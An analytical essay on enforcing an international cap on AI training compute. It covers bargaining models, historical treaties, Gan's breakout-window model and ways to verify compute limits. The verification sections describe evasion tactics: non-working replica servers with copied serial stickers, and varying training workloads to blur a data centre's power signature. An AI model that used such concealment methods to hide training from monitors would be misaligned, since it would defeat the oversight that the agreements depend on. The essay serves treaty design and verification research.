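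An impatient state is more tempted to cheat, so the others must give it more to keep it in the deal, even though patience usually helps a bargainer. Fearon's condition for compliance implies the same. With the payoffs from the earlier example and a detection lag of one year, a leader that discounted the future by 10% a year would comply with a deal that gave it any share of the benefits. At a discount rate of 50%, it would need a share of at least 47%.

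Blaydes found that OPEC allowed its relatively poor, populous and unstable members to overproduce, which fits the model if those governments are the impatient ones. Goodrich (2006), in *A Comment on 'Rewarding Impatience'*, disputed the statistics, reporting computer-related errors in them. Blaydes (2006), in *'Rewarding Impatience' Revisited*, pointed out that this criticism concerned only the article's statistics, and it leaves the theoretical argument intact.

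A more basic objection is that OPEC may not restrict production at all. In *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, Colgan (2014) found that OPEC as a whole exceeded its quotas 96% of the time between 1982 and 2009. Its nine main members exceeded theirs by 10% on average, and changes in their quotas explained at most 1.8% of the monthly changes in their output. After allowing for differences such as investment risk and reserves per person, Colgan found that members did not deplete their reserves significantly more slowly than other producers. Blaydes compared OPEC members only with each other, so that study cannot show that there were any cartel profits to divide. A poor country may simply pump as much as it can because it needs the money.

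Other economists do find some cooperation within OPEC, and Griffin and Xiong calculated in *The Incentive to Cheat* that Saudi Arabia does best by punishing members that cheat. But members overproduced widely and persistently, which suggests that enforcement was OPEC's main problem. If Blaydes is right, the difficulty of enforcement also determined who got the better terms.

A government under pressure to deliver quick growth from AI might win a looser cap in the same way, because the others would doubt that it would keep to a strict one. Small breaches would matter less than they do in oil. At the recent pace of growth in training compute, a run 10% above the cap would be only about three weeks ahead of the largest permitted run. The danger is a secret run many times larger than the cap. Other countries could not tolerate that for decades, the way OPEC members have tolerated overproduction.

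### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of a treaty that overcame both problems. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Every country benefits from the ozone layer whether or not it gives up CFCs, so each had a reason to stay out and let the others bear the cost.

Members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which the OECD describes as a novel approach. Poorer countries also received payments to help them switch. India initially refused to join because it planned to produce and use more CFCs. It signed in 1992, when payments were on offer and its potential export market was shrinking, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Each new member shrank the market outside the treaty, which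 increased the pressure on the remaining countries to join. Diplomats call such a treaty self-enforcing, because countries are better off joining and complying than staying out or cheating.

The economist Scott Barrett has long contrasted this design with climate treaties. He argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that a climate treaty must attract members, make them comply and require them to cut emissions substantially. In his view the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, did none of these. The United States never ratified it, and Canada's emissions in 2005 were 30% above its target. After the American withdrawal, Canada and Japan said they would ratify only if they received more generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests. The remaining countries agreed to a weaker treaty to keep them in.

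Montreal's combination of strong enforcement and wide membership is consistent with Fearon's model, because its trade restrictions work differently from better monitoring. They raise the cost of staying outside, which in the model both shortens the standoff over terms and makes the agreement easier to keep. Payments also help, because negotiators can compensate a reluctant country without rewriting the limits. The extent to which easier enforcement harms bargaining therefore depends partly on how states make enforcement easier.

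Members of an AI treaty could likewise refuse to sell advanced chips to countries outside it, which might draw in smaller countries that depend on imported chips. This would put less pressure on the United States and China, since both know the treaty needs them. A ban on CFCs also created a market for substitutes that chemical companies could sell, whereas a developer that had to stop a training run would have no such replacement to sell.

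### Compliance with undemanding treaties

States comply with most of the treaties they sign and seldom punish one another for breaches. Some scholars conclude that enforcement matters little and that most breaches result from ambiguous rules or a lack of administrative capacity. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) reply that states may comply because most treaties require little of them. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes than before, perhaps because it has switched to easier music.

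They call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100% can agree to cut them. Threatening to suspend the deal for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut. The largest cut the countries can sustain is about 37%, and that requires the threat of ending the deal permanently.

The history of arms control partly supports this. SALT I froze the number of land-based missile launchers at about the existing level, and its successor, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70%. Enforcement may have caused little trouble in the SALT talks because the limits were loose, which weakens Fearon's use of SALT as evidence. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was much more ambitious, and its parties often violated it. One Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than Japan had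 announced, and the United States did not detect most of Japan's violations.

Enforcement of trade agreements became stronger as the agreements became deeper. Under the WTO, a country that wins a dispute can retaliate unless every member objects. Downs and colleagues argue that governments would not have accepted the Uruguay Round's deeper cuts without such protection against cheating.

A penalty can also work without anyone imposing it. Barrett writes that the United States introduced steel tariffs in 2002 and lost a WTO case over them. The European Union then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus fruit, and President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin in December 2003. A count of penalties imposed would leave out this success. But the dispute lasted more than a year, and Barrett suspects that violations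 are attractive because of such delays.

Downs and colleagues count even the Montreal Protocol as shallow. Most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before ratification, and Barrett wrote in 1994 that the treaty might not have improved much on what countries would have done anyway. But India had been planning to produce more CFCs, which suggests that the treaty was deeper for some members than for others.

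Their argument is hard to test, because nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty, and they admit that their estimates of depth are crude. They also have to explain the deeper arms treaties of the late Cold War, which had no enforcement provisions. They suggest that these cuts looked deep only compared with the plans of a Soviet system that was disappearing. This is plausible for the 1991 treaty that cut strategic warheads by 40%, but less convincing for the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, signed four years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

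An AI cap could begin as a shallow agreement and soon become a deep one. The highest limit among current proposals, 10²⁷ FLOP, is twice the largest publicly known training run, so developers could at first comply without changing anything. If the largest runs would otherwise grow fivefold a year, the cap would begin to bind after about five months. From then on, the temptation to cheat and the penalty needed to deter it would both grow, even with the treaty's text unchanged. Perfect compliance in the first few months would therefore be weak evidence that the cap would hold in the third year.

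## How much time a country has to answer a secret breach

In Fearon's model, the threat of losing future cooperation deters cheating only if a state that discovers a breach can still retaliate. Countries in disputes over tariffs or oil quotas could always retaliate. A secret training run, however, might produce an AI system capable enough to disable a rival's weapons or data centres, and the rival would then have no later chance to punish the violator.

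In the worked example from Fearon's model, the freeze gave the leader 0.7 a year, and cheating gave it 1.5 a year until the follower responded. Suppose that a breach becomes decisive after one year, and that a leader who gets that far keeps the 1.5 for good. If the follower can respond within six months, the earlier result still holds. If it needs 18 months, the leader compares 1.5 a year forever with 0.7 a year forever and cheats at any discount rate. A more patient leader has even more reason to cheat, because it puts more weight on a permanent advantage.

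Arms control specialists call a secret advance of this kind a breakout. The response window is the time a country has to detect a breakout and react to it before the violator gains a decisive advantage.

Nobody knows whether a lead in AI would be decisive. Stafford and Trager (2022) compare two nuclear races in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft. Once both superpowers could destroy each other, another warhead added little. In the race for the first bomb, a country gained almost nothing until it finished a weapon, which then gave it a very large advantage. They place AI closer to the race for the first bomb, although AI research also pays off along the way. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that power could shift so suddenly that it makes little sense to think of the outcome as divided into shares. That is a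 good reason not to assume that rivals would divide the gains after a race, but two governments could still bargain over a cap before either has won.

### Earlier models of technology races

The early models of AI races had no agreement to break. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each has a randomly drawn capability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The winner causes a disaster with a probability equal to the share of safety it gave up. In one case, capability varies as much as safety can, nobody knows any team's capability, and each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Two teams then each give up half of their safety, and five teams each give up four-fifths. If the two teams learn their own capabilities, or each other's as well, the risk of disaster rises from 50%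 to 67%.

The best-scoring team always wins that race. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck play a part and varied how decisive a small lead is. In their formula, a performance lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1 and a 99% chance if it is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, while those who learn that they are close cut safety to win. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study a similar choice between speed and safety and find that dividing an industry's resources among more firms raises the risk.

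Stafford and Trager added an agreement to a model in which two countries do research over many periods. Any discovery might turn out to be a transformative AI, which ends the game. Under the agreement, the laggard does no research, and the leader gives the laggard one older discovery each time it makes a new one. Any breach restarts the race. The idea comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered countries civilian nuclear technology if they gave up nuclear weapons.

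When the stakes are high and the near-term benefits of research are moderate, this bargain works only if the gap between the countries is neither too small nor too large. In one numerical example, it works when the gap is two discoveries. The laggard would rather race if the gap is one, and the leader would rather keep its discoveries to itself if the gap is three or more. Sharing keeps the gap steady, so the laggard can still punish the leader. Cash payments can fail because they don't keep the gap steady. The leader would stop paying once the laggard fell too far behind to threaten it, and a laggard that foresaw this would never agree.

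In some versions of the model, the bargain survives even if the leader cannot see the laggard's research. Secret research costs money and might cause an accident that exposes it, while a laggard that complies receives technology for free. But the result holds only for some values of the inputs, and the draft does not calculate how quickly a country would have to catch a breach.

### How a follower catches up with a paused leader

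Gan's model calculates how much time a country has to answer a secret breach. It assumes both countries pause when the leader's AI can automate machine learning engineering. At full speed, the leader would need another 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower is six months behind.

If the follower secretly resumes work, it progresses through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Let a be the speed of its own research, G the gap in capability, and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The follower then advances at a speed of a + δG. If a stays constant, it catches up after

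ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months.

Because diffusion depends on the gap, the follower slows down as it gets closer. Suppose diffusion supplies 80% of its progress at first. Its speed falls to 60% of the initial level when it has closed half the gap, and to 20% just before it catches up. It therefore takes about 12 months to close a six-month lead.

Gan inferred the role of diffusion, rather than measuring it, from two figures from the AI Futures Project, a group whose Plan A proposes a long US-China pause. These were a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time. In the full version of the model, where research speeds up over time, diffusion would have to account for 81% of the follower's initial progress to produce those figures. The result is sensitive to the lead. In the constant-speed version, a four-month lead with the same catch-up time would imply 94%, and an eight-month lead 58%.

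During the pause, the gap stays the same but the stock of chips keeps growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast, so a country's research capacity doubles every year. A follower that breaks out later starts from the same capability but has more chips, so it catches up sooner. It takes 12 months if it breaks out at the start of the pause, 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

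A fixed standard for inspections would therefore become inadequate even if no one broke the rules. Detecting a breakout within ten months is fast enough at the start of the pause. If the breakout begins a year into the pause, the follower will have overtaken the leader by the time it is detected. Restarting training also uses up part of the time available to respond.

### Why the victim would restart

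Gan then asks whether both countries would choose to comply. Each decides whether to pause or secretly advance, with these payoffs before the cost of monitoring (the leader's first):

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The payoffs are calculated from invented values. Each country values survival at 1 and full control over the outcome at 4, and it expects half of that control under cooperation or in an open race. A catastrophe, which would destroy all of this value, has a 10% chance if both countries pause, 20% if one develops AI and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Cooperation is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. An open race is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0, and pausing while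 the rival breaks out is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

This is a prisoners' dilemma in which punishment comes in the same round rather than in future ones. If inspectors find the breakout within the response window, the victim can restart its own program, which turns the breakout into an open race worth 1.0 to each side.

The threat to restart is credible only if the victim would carry it out. Restarting wins back a share of control, but it also costs money and makes a catastrophe more likely. The condition is

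(1 − p₂) × share of control × value of control > extra development cost + (p₂ − p₁) × value of survival,

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances of catastrophe when one country advances and when both do. In the example, the left side is 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2 and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, so the victim restarts.

The margin is fairly small. If the danger of an open race rose from 40% to more than 53% and nothing else changed, the victim would rather wait, and a potential violator would know it. A more dangerous race gives both countries more reason to want an agreement, but it can also remove the threat that enforces it.

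### How much monitoring is enough

A country that breaks out gets a payoff of 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if inspectors find out in time. Complying gives it 2.5. It is indifferent between breaking out and complying when the chance of timely detection is (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. Inspections can deter a breach without near-certain detection because the country would lose 1.5 by being caught and gain only 0.7 by succeeding.

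Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of findings inspectors would make per month during a breakout. The chance of at least one finding within w months is 1 − e⁻ᵐʷ. For that chance to reach 32% in 12 months, m must be about 0.032, so inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a breakout.

There is also a limit to what the countries will pay. Monitoring costs each of them 27m in the example, and cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race. They will therefore accept at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. In general, an agreement can work only if some level of monitoring satisfies both bounds:

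ln[(B − R)/(C − R)]/w ≤ m ≤ (C − R)/k,

where B, C and R are the payoffs from a breakout, cooperation and a race, and k is the cost of one unit of monitoring. With the example's numbers, the logarithm is 0.383. The two bounds meet when w = 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window. If the response window is any shorter, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs more than cooperation is worth.

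The table follows the agreement through the pause, with no delay in restarting.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed | Payoff from cooperation after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Catch-up time reaches the critical window at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter a breakout at month 24, but the agreement would then be worth 0.70 to each country, less than the 1.0 each would get from racing, so both would refuse to pay.

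The minimum level of monitoring would deter a breakout, but a country that tried one anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A government unsure of its rival's payoffs might want better odds. Cutting the chance of success to 10% would take 0.19 findings a month at the start of the pause, more than three times what the countries in the example would pay for.

### What would make the agreement last longer

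Gan's example is useful mainly for comparing changes to an agreement:

| Change | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month in which cooperation can be supported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.89 | 10.9 |
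| Compute doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |
| Diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's initial progress | 6.89 | 2.5 |

Matched safety research makes cooperation less dangerous without helping either side to break out. In Gan's simulation of a three-year pause, it cuts the chance of catastrophe by 32%, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan applies the same cut to the 10% risk assumed in the game, which raises the payoff for cooperating from 2.5 to about 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, so a 27% chance of detection is enough to deter it. The countries will also pay for more monitoring because they have more to protect. Together, these small effects add more than six months to the agreement. Inspectors would also have to check the safety research, but the agreement would still last longer than in the original example unless this raised the cost of monitoring by more than about 27%.

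Halving the cost of monitoring lets the countries buy twice as much of it, which shortens the critical window to 3.45 months. The agreement then lasts until month 31.8, when a 36-month pause has about four months left. A follower that broke out after that would not have time to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule, so Gan's game no longer applies.

Slower growth in compute would also help. In the model, the window shrinks only because chips accumulate during the pause, so an agreement that capped the follower's stock of chips as well as its training runs would stop the window from shrinking.

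The problem is hardest when the countries are nearly equal. A follower that relies more on its own research slows less as it approaches the leader, and its research gains more from new chips. If it had as much compute as the leader and needed no diffusion, it would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. In the example, an agreement with such a rival could not start unless monitoring became cheaper.

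If the countries start with equal capability, any secret advance immediately puts the violator ahead, and the result depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a lead equal to six months of full-speed progress is decisive, cooperation is never possible at the original monitoring cost. If the lead must be 12 months, cooperation lasts until month 12.4.

### How far to trust the result

The biggest weakness is the meaning of "decisive", since Gan treats the leader as having lost its position once the follower overtakes it. If the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader does nothing for the whole 36 months, the follower does overtake it. But the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6, because the follower has nobody to learn from once it is ahead, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's speed at the same capability.

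Gan acknowledges that the game therefore describes a temporary lead that is valuable in itself, for instance because a country can use it before either side finishes. If such a lead were not decisive, the leader could still retaliate after being overtaken, and the case for abandoning Fearon's repeated game would be much weaker.

The dates also depend heavily on invented payoffs. In Gan's simulation of the physical model, racing from the start carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, twice the 40% assumed in the game. When Gan puts the simulated risks into the game, the leader would at first rather wait than restart in response to a breakout, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research during the pause makes a race more survivable, and the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where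 a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible immediately, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement fails after month 0.1.

Even the simulated benefit of pausing depends on whether the first country to reach the final milestone can make the other's AI safe too. With a two-year mutual pause, the risk of catastrophe is 7% if it can, but 79% if the other country's program runs on to completion. Month 18.9 therefore only illustrates how the parts fit together and should not guide the length of a treaty.

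Satisfying both bounds does not guarantee cooperation either. A country that expects its rival to cheat gets 1.0 by racing. If it pauses, it gets 1.0 if inspectors find the breach in time and 0.6 if they don't. Racing is therefore still an equilibrium, however good the inspections are.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study this problem of expectations with two firms that can stop development permanently. Each is unsure whether its rival is the kind of firm that never stops. If trust is low, neither stops and disaster is certain. With intermediate trust, the firms may stop immediately or race forever. Faster monitoring can then make matters worse at first, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Once detection is fast enough, stopping first becomes safe again. The countries in Gan's model avoid this problem because they begin their pause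 together.

A separate model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), supports the claim that slow detection undermines restraint. Two firms can hold their capabilities to the pace of safety research, but each sees its rival's progress only after a lag. A firm that races in secret builds a lead that grows with the lag, and its rival can later match its speed but never close the gap. When the danger is moderate, both firms hold back only if the lag is short enough. When the danger is low, they never hold back permanently.

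If the danger is high enough, Fudenberg and Koh's firms can sustain restraint at any lag, whereas the threat to restart fails in Gan's most dangerous scenario. The difference seems to come from what the competitors stand to gain. The firms earn gradually more as their AI improves, and a firm that races alone exposes itself to disaster. Gan's countries can win control over the outcome, which they value four times as much as survival without it. Whether extreme danger helps or hurts an agreement therefore depends on how much governments think they could win.

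Gan also leaves out the security loss from inspections that Coe and Vaynman emphasise, but a simple version is easy to add. Suppose admitting inspectors reduces each country's security by 0.2, whether or not anyone cheats. The countries would then pay for less monitoring, and the agreement would end around month 14.6 instead of month 18.9. A security loss above about 0.64 would rule out the agreement from the start. The real loss would probably rise with the number of inspections, so it would be largest near the end of the pause, when the agreement needs the most monitoring.

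Finally, every finding in the model is true and public. A real inspector might mistake permitted work for a breakout, and the threat to restart could then begin a race between two countries that had both complied.

### The response window and the terms of a deal

In Gan's model, the leader proposes a level of monitoring and the follower accepts or refuses, but they do not bargain over how to divide the gains from cooperation. Stafford and Trager likewise fix the exchange of technology in advance, and the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model never negotiate. Fearon's model has a contest over terms but no breach that ends the game. No published model appears to combine a shrinking response window with a contest over terms.

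Extending Gan's example gives a rough idea of what such a model might show. Suppose the countries could also choose a deal that moves 0.2 of the payoff from cooperation to one side, perhaps through a payment. The payoffs from a breakout and a race stay the same, and the leader's window remains 12 months, as in Gan's main example.

| Payoffs from cooperation (leader, follower) | Follower's catch-up time needed (months) | Last month in which the deal would hold |
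|---|---|---|
| 2.7, 2.3 | 10.9 | About 4 |
| 2.5, 2.5 | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| 2.3, 2.7 | 5.4 | About 26 |

The deal that favours the leader fails early because the follower gains less from it, and so is more tempted to break out and less willing to pay for monitoring. At the start of the pause, all three deals would hold, so each side would have a reason to hold out for better terms, as in Fearon's model. By month 20, only the deal that favours the follower would still hold, and the leader would have to accept it or let the pause collapse.

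These dates apply to reviews of a pause that has already begun. During a standoff before any agreement, both countries would still be training models and the gap could change, so the sketch cannot show how long the first negotiation would last. It suggests the two sides would disagree about how long a pause should last as well as what it should limit. A leader that expected to lose bargaining power at each review would have reason to insist on a short pause or a cap on the follower's chips.

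## How breaches of a compute limit would be detected

In Gan's model, countries buy detection as a monthly service, but real inspectors would have to combine several kinds of evidence. A secret training run needs chips, a building, electricity and staff, and any of these can reveal it. How easy the run is to detect depends mostly on its size.

### How many chips a secret run needs

The chips in the first worked example each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. In six months, or about 1.58 × 10⁷ seconds, each performs 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. A secret six-month run of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore needs about 1,600 chips, and one of 10²⁴ needs about 160. The table also lists the power and cooling that a site with these chips would need, based on figures from Koopmanschap and Barten.

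| Secret run (FLOP) | Chips needed for six months | Power | Cooling equipment outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 160,000 | 160 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant |
| 10²⁶ | 16,000 | 16 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant |
| 10²⁵ | 1,600 | 1.6 MW | Air-cooled units like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 10²⁴ | 160 | 0.16 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units |

A violator willing to take a year would need even fewer chips, since 800 could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in that time. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) sets the lowest proposed limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, and would monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. Sixteen chips would take about five years to reach that limit, so the monitoring threshold leaves a wide margin, but inspectors would have to track equipment that fits into two servers.

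### Following chips from the factory

New chips are easiest to count at the factories that make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Counting chips at the factories would reveal production figures but nothing about anyone's models. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, and probably not in the next few years. If counting failed, the parties could stop chip production altogether.

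Chips are harder to track after they leave the factory. Nvidia sells some directly and others through server builders and distributors, which often supply many small resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the source of the ratings below, compares ways of checking where chips have gone. It focuses on US export controls and on methods that could be in place within about a year, but Avellar and Grunewald expect the same methods to be useful for international agreements.

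| Method | Already in use? | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking sales and shipping documents | Largely | Low | Low | Forged papers and shell companies |
| Timing a chip's reply to a signal | No | High | Low | Rerouted signals |
| Recalling randomly chosen chips | No | High | Moderate | Replicas and swapped serial numbers |
| Live video of a data centre | Largely | Medium | Moderate | AI-generated footage |
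| On-site inspection | Yes | High | High | Dummy equipment |

A trusted server at a known location can check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a message that only that chip can answer, using a secret key it holds. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is far away, since the signal may have taken a detour. Engineers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own for its newer Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chips' software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The check is almost immediate and reveals only the chip's location, but it cannot track chips in transit or in a warehouse.

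Under a recall, the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship the requested chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office, which leaves little time to bring back any that are in another country. The chance of detection depends on how many chips are missing. Suppose an owner of 100,000 chips has diverted 1,600 of them, enough for a six-month run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A random request for 100 chips has an 80% chance of including a missing one. If the owner has diverted only 160, the chance falls to 15%, and inspectors would have to recall about 1,000 chips for an 80% chance. At the failure rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, this owner would replace about 450 chips a year anyway. A US-China agreement would also need a neutral place to send the chips, since neither country would want to hand them to the other's embassy.

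Tracking new chips would not cover those already sold. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect researchers could trace much of the remainder, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. That is enough for about 600 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, although they presumably belong to many different owners.

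### Inspecting declared data centres

An agreement would probably begin with each party declaring its data centres and the chips in them. Inspectors could then compare the serial numbers in the racks with the sales records. Paper reports alone would be too slow. Foreign data centres that import American chips under one existing US scheme report their inventories twice a year, so a six-month secret training run could be almost over by the next report.

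Inspectors also have to check that the equipment is real. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the men had already shipped the servers when inspectors came, so they put out non-working replicas with copied labels and serial-number stickers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether equipment works and checking people's credentials against a list submitted in advance. Better still, inspectors could switch on a sample of chips and have each prove its identity with its secret key.

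Inspecting by video costs less than visiting in person, and inspectors can ask staff to do something unexpected, such as opening a particular rack, to show that the footage is live. But Avellar and Grunewald think real-time deepfakes are a serious threat.

A reliable count of a site's chips gives an upper limit on how much it could have computed. A site with 1,000 chips would need nine and a half months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, so a quarterly visit to confirm the count might be enough. A site with 10,000 chips could do it in a month, so inspectors there also need to know what the chips were doing.

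*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, an article from AI Frontiers, proposes placing inspectors alongside staff in laboratories and data centres, with access to digital records and the right to question employees. It argues that this would make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide, which seems right for declared sites. This arrangement needs no new technology, but it would expose more information than any other.

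### Checking what the chips computed

The most direct evidence is a record of the training itself. A developer would keep its code, its data and regular snapshots of the model. Inspectors would repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the run and compare the results with the snapshots. Repeating 1% of a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy 1,000 chips for about three days. These checks can catch a developer that lies about a declared run, but not one that fails to declare a run, so inspectors also need to account for all of each chip's working time.

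Chips could log their own activity, and devices on the network cables could record the data that passes between chips. But both sides would have to trust whatever does the recording. China would have reason to doubt the log of an American chip, and an American company would not want a Chinese device on its network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) aims to fingerprint everything that enters or leaves a cluster without needing a processor that both sides trust. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and it changes if anyone alters the data.

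A power meter avoids much of this difficulty because it can sit outside the operator's control. About once a second during training, thousands of chips compute at full power and then exchange results at lower power, so the site's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Answering users' requests produces no such rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote software that follows the rhythm even as it drifts. In simulations with a meter that took at least two readings a second, the software detected 96% or more of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

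They then tried eight ways of hiding the training. Only one worked against their software, and it involved varying the amount of work in each step enough to blur the rhythm. This method hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of observation still caught at least 87% of the runs. It also made learning less efficient, so in small-scale training an operator needed 93% to 267% more compute to get an equally good model. If that carried over to large models, a violator would need 3,100 to 5,800 chips for the work that 1,600 could otherwise do.

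All of the power data came from a model of a data centre, so nobody yet knows how well the method works at a real one. The method detects a regular cycle in power use, so other loads with a similar cycle can also trigger it. It does not show whether a training run has passed the limit. It would be most useful at a site that has declared that it does no training.

A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute observation would produce about three alarms a day at an innocent site. Kimpson and colleagues' day-long test has a rate of 0.1%, but testing a thousand sites daily would still produce about one false alarm a day. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) illustrates how an honest mistake can end an agreement. Germany and Britain at first refrained from bombing each other's cities in the Second World War, but in August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and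 hit central London. Britain retaliated against Berlin, and the restraint collapsed. An alarm from a power meter should therefore lead to a closer inspection before either side treats it as a breach.

### Finding undeclared sites

None of these methods helps at a site that inspectors don't know about. In the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities and, as Avellar and Grunewald recall, failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. It later began using a much broader range of information about each country.

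Satellite monitoring requires no permission and reveals only what is visible from above. Data centres are recognisable in the images mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a classifier built by Joshua Clymer that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100 chips. Smaller sites can be hard to recognise because they can use the same cooling units as supermarkets or office blocks.

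Electricity records may not distinguish data centres from other customers. Data centres use power day and night, unlike most businesses, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. The world has somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, but millions of ordinary commercial customers also use about 0.1 MW. Inspectors would need the local utility's help to get the records, and a government hiding a site could withhold or falsify them.

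Insiders can reveal a site of any size. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection among its proposed mechanisms and warns that self-reporting cannot replace outside checks. But a small site employs fewer people who might talk, and nobody can predict when they will. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons program from the United States for years after the Gulf War. According to Coe and Vaynman, the program was exposed only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

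### The enforcement breaking point

These methods can be compared by what Koopmanschap and Barten call the enforcement breaking point, the training threshold or facility size at which a policy stops working. Tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones have no clear breaking point, because inspectors follow each chip individually, so a lower limit makes the work more expensive but not impossible. The search for undeclared sites has a breaking point at a facility size of about 10,000 H100s, if nobody is trying to conceal the site.

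In six months, 10,000 of these chips could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would breach a limit of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ but is well below 10²⁷. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. A site with 100,000 chips could perform 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in six months and about 1.3 × 10²⁷ in a year. The one-year total would exceed even the highest proposed limit.

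These figures are uncertain. The 10,000-chip estimate is based on one piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also say that concealment needs more study.

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous ability without changing what a satellite can see, so the agreement needs a lower limit to prevent that ability. Suppose an ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and, for illustration, the requirement falls by two-thirds each year. A six-month secret run then needs 16,000 chips at first, 5,300 after a year and 1,800 after two. The number of chips drops below the breaking point after about five months. If the parties leave the limit at 10²⁶ FLOP, they can still police it, but a developer can reach the ability without exceeding it.

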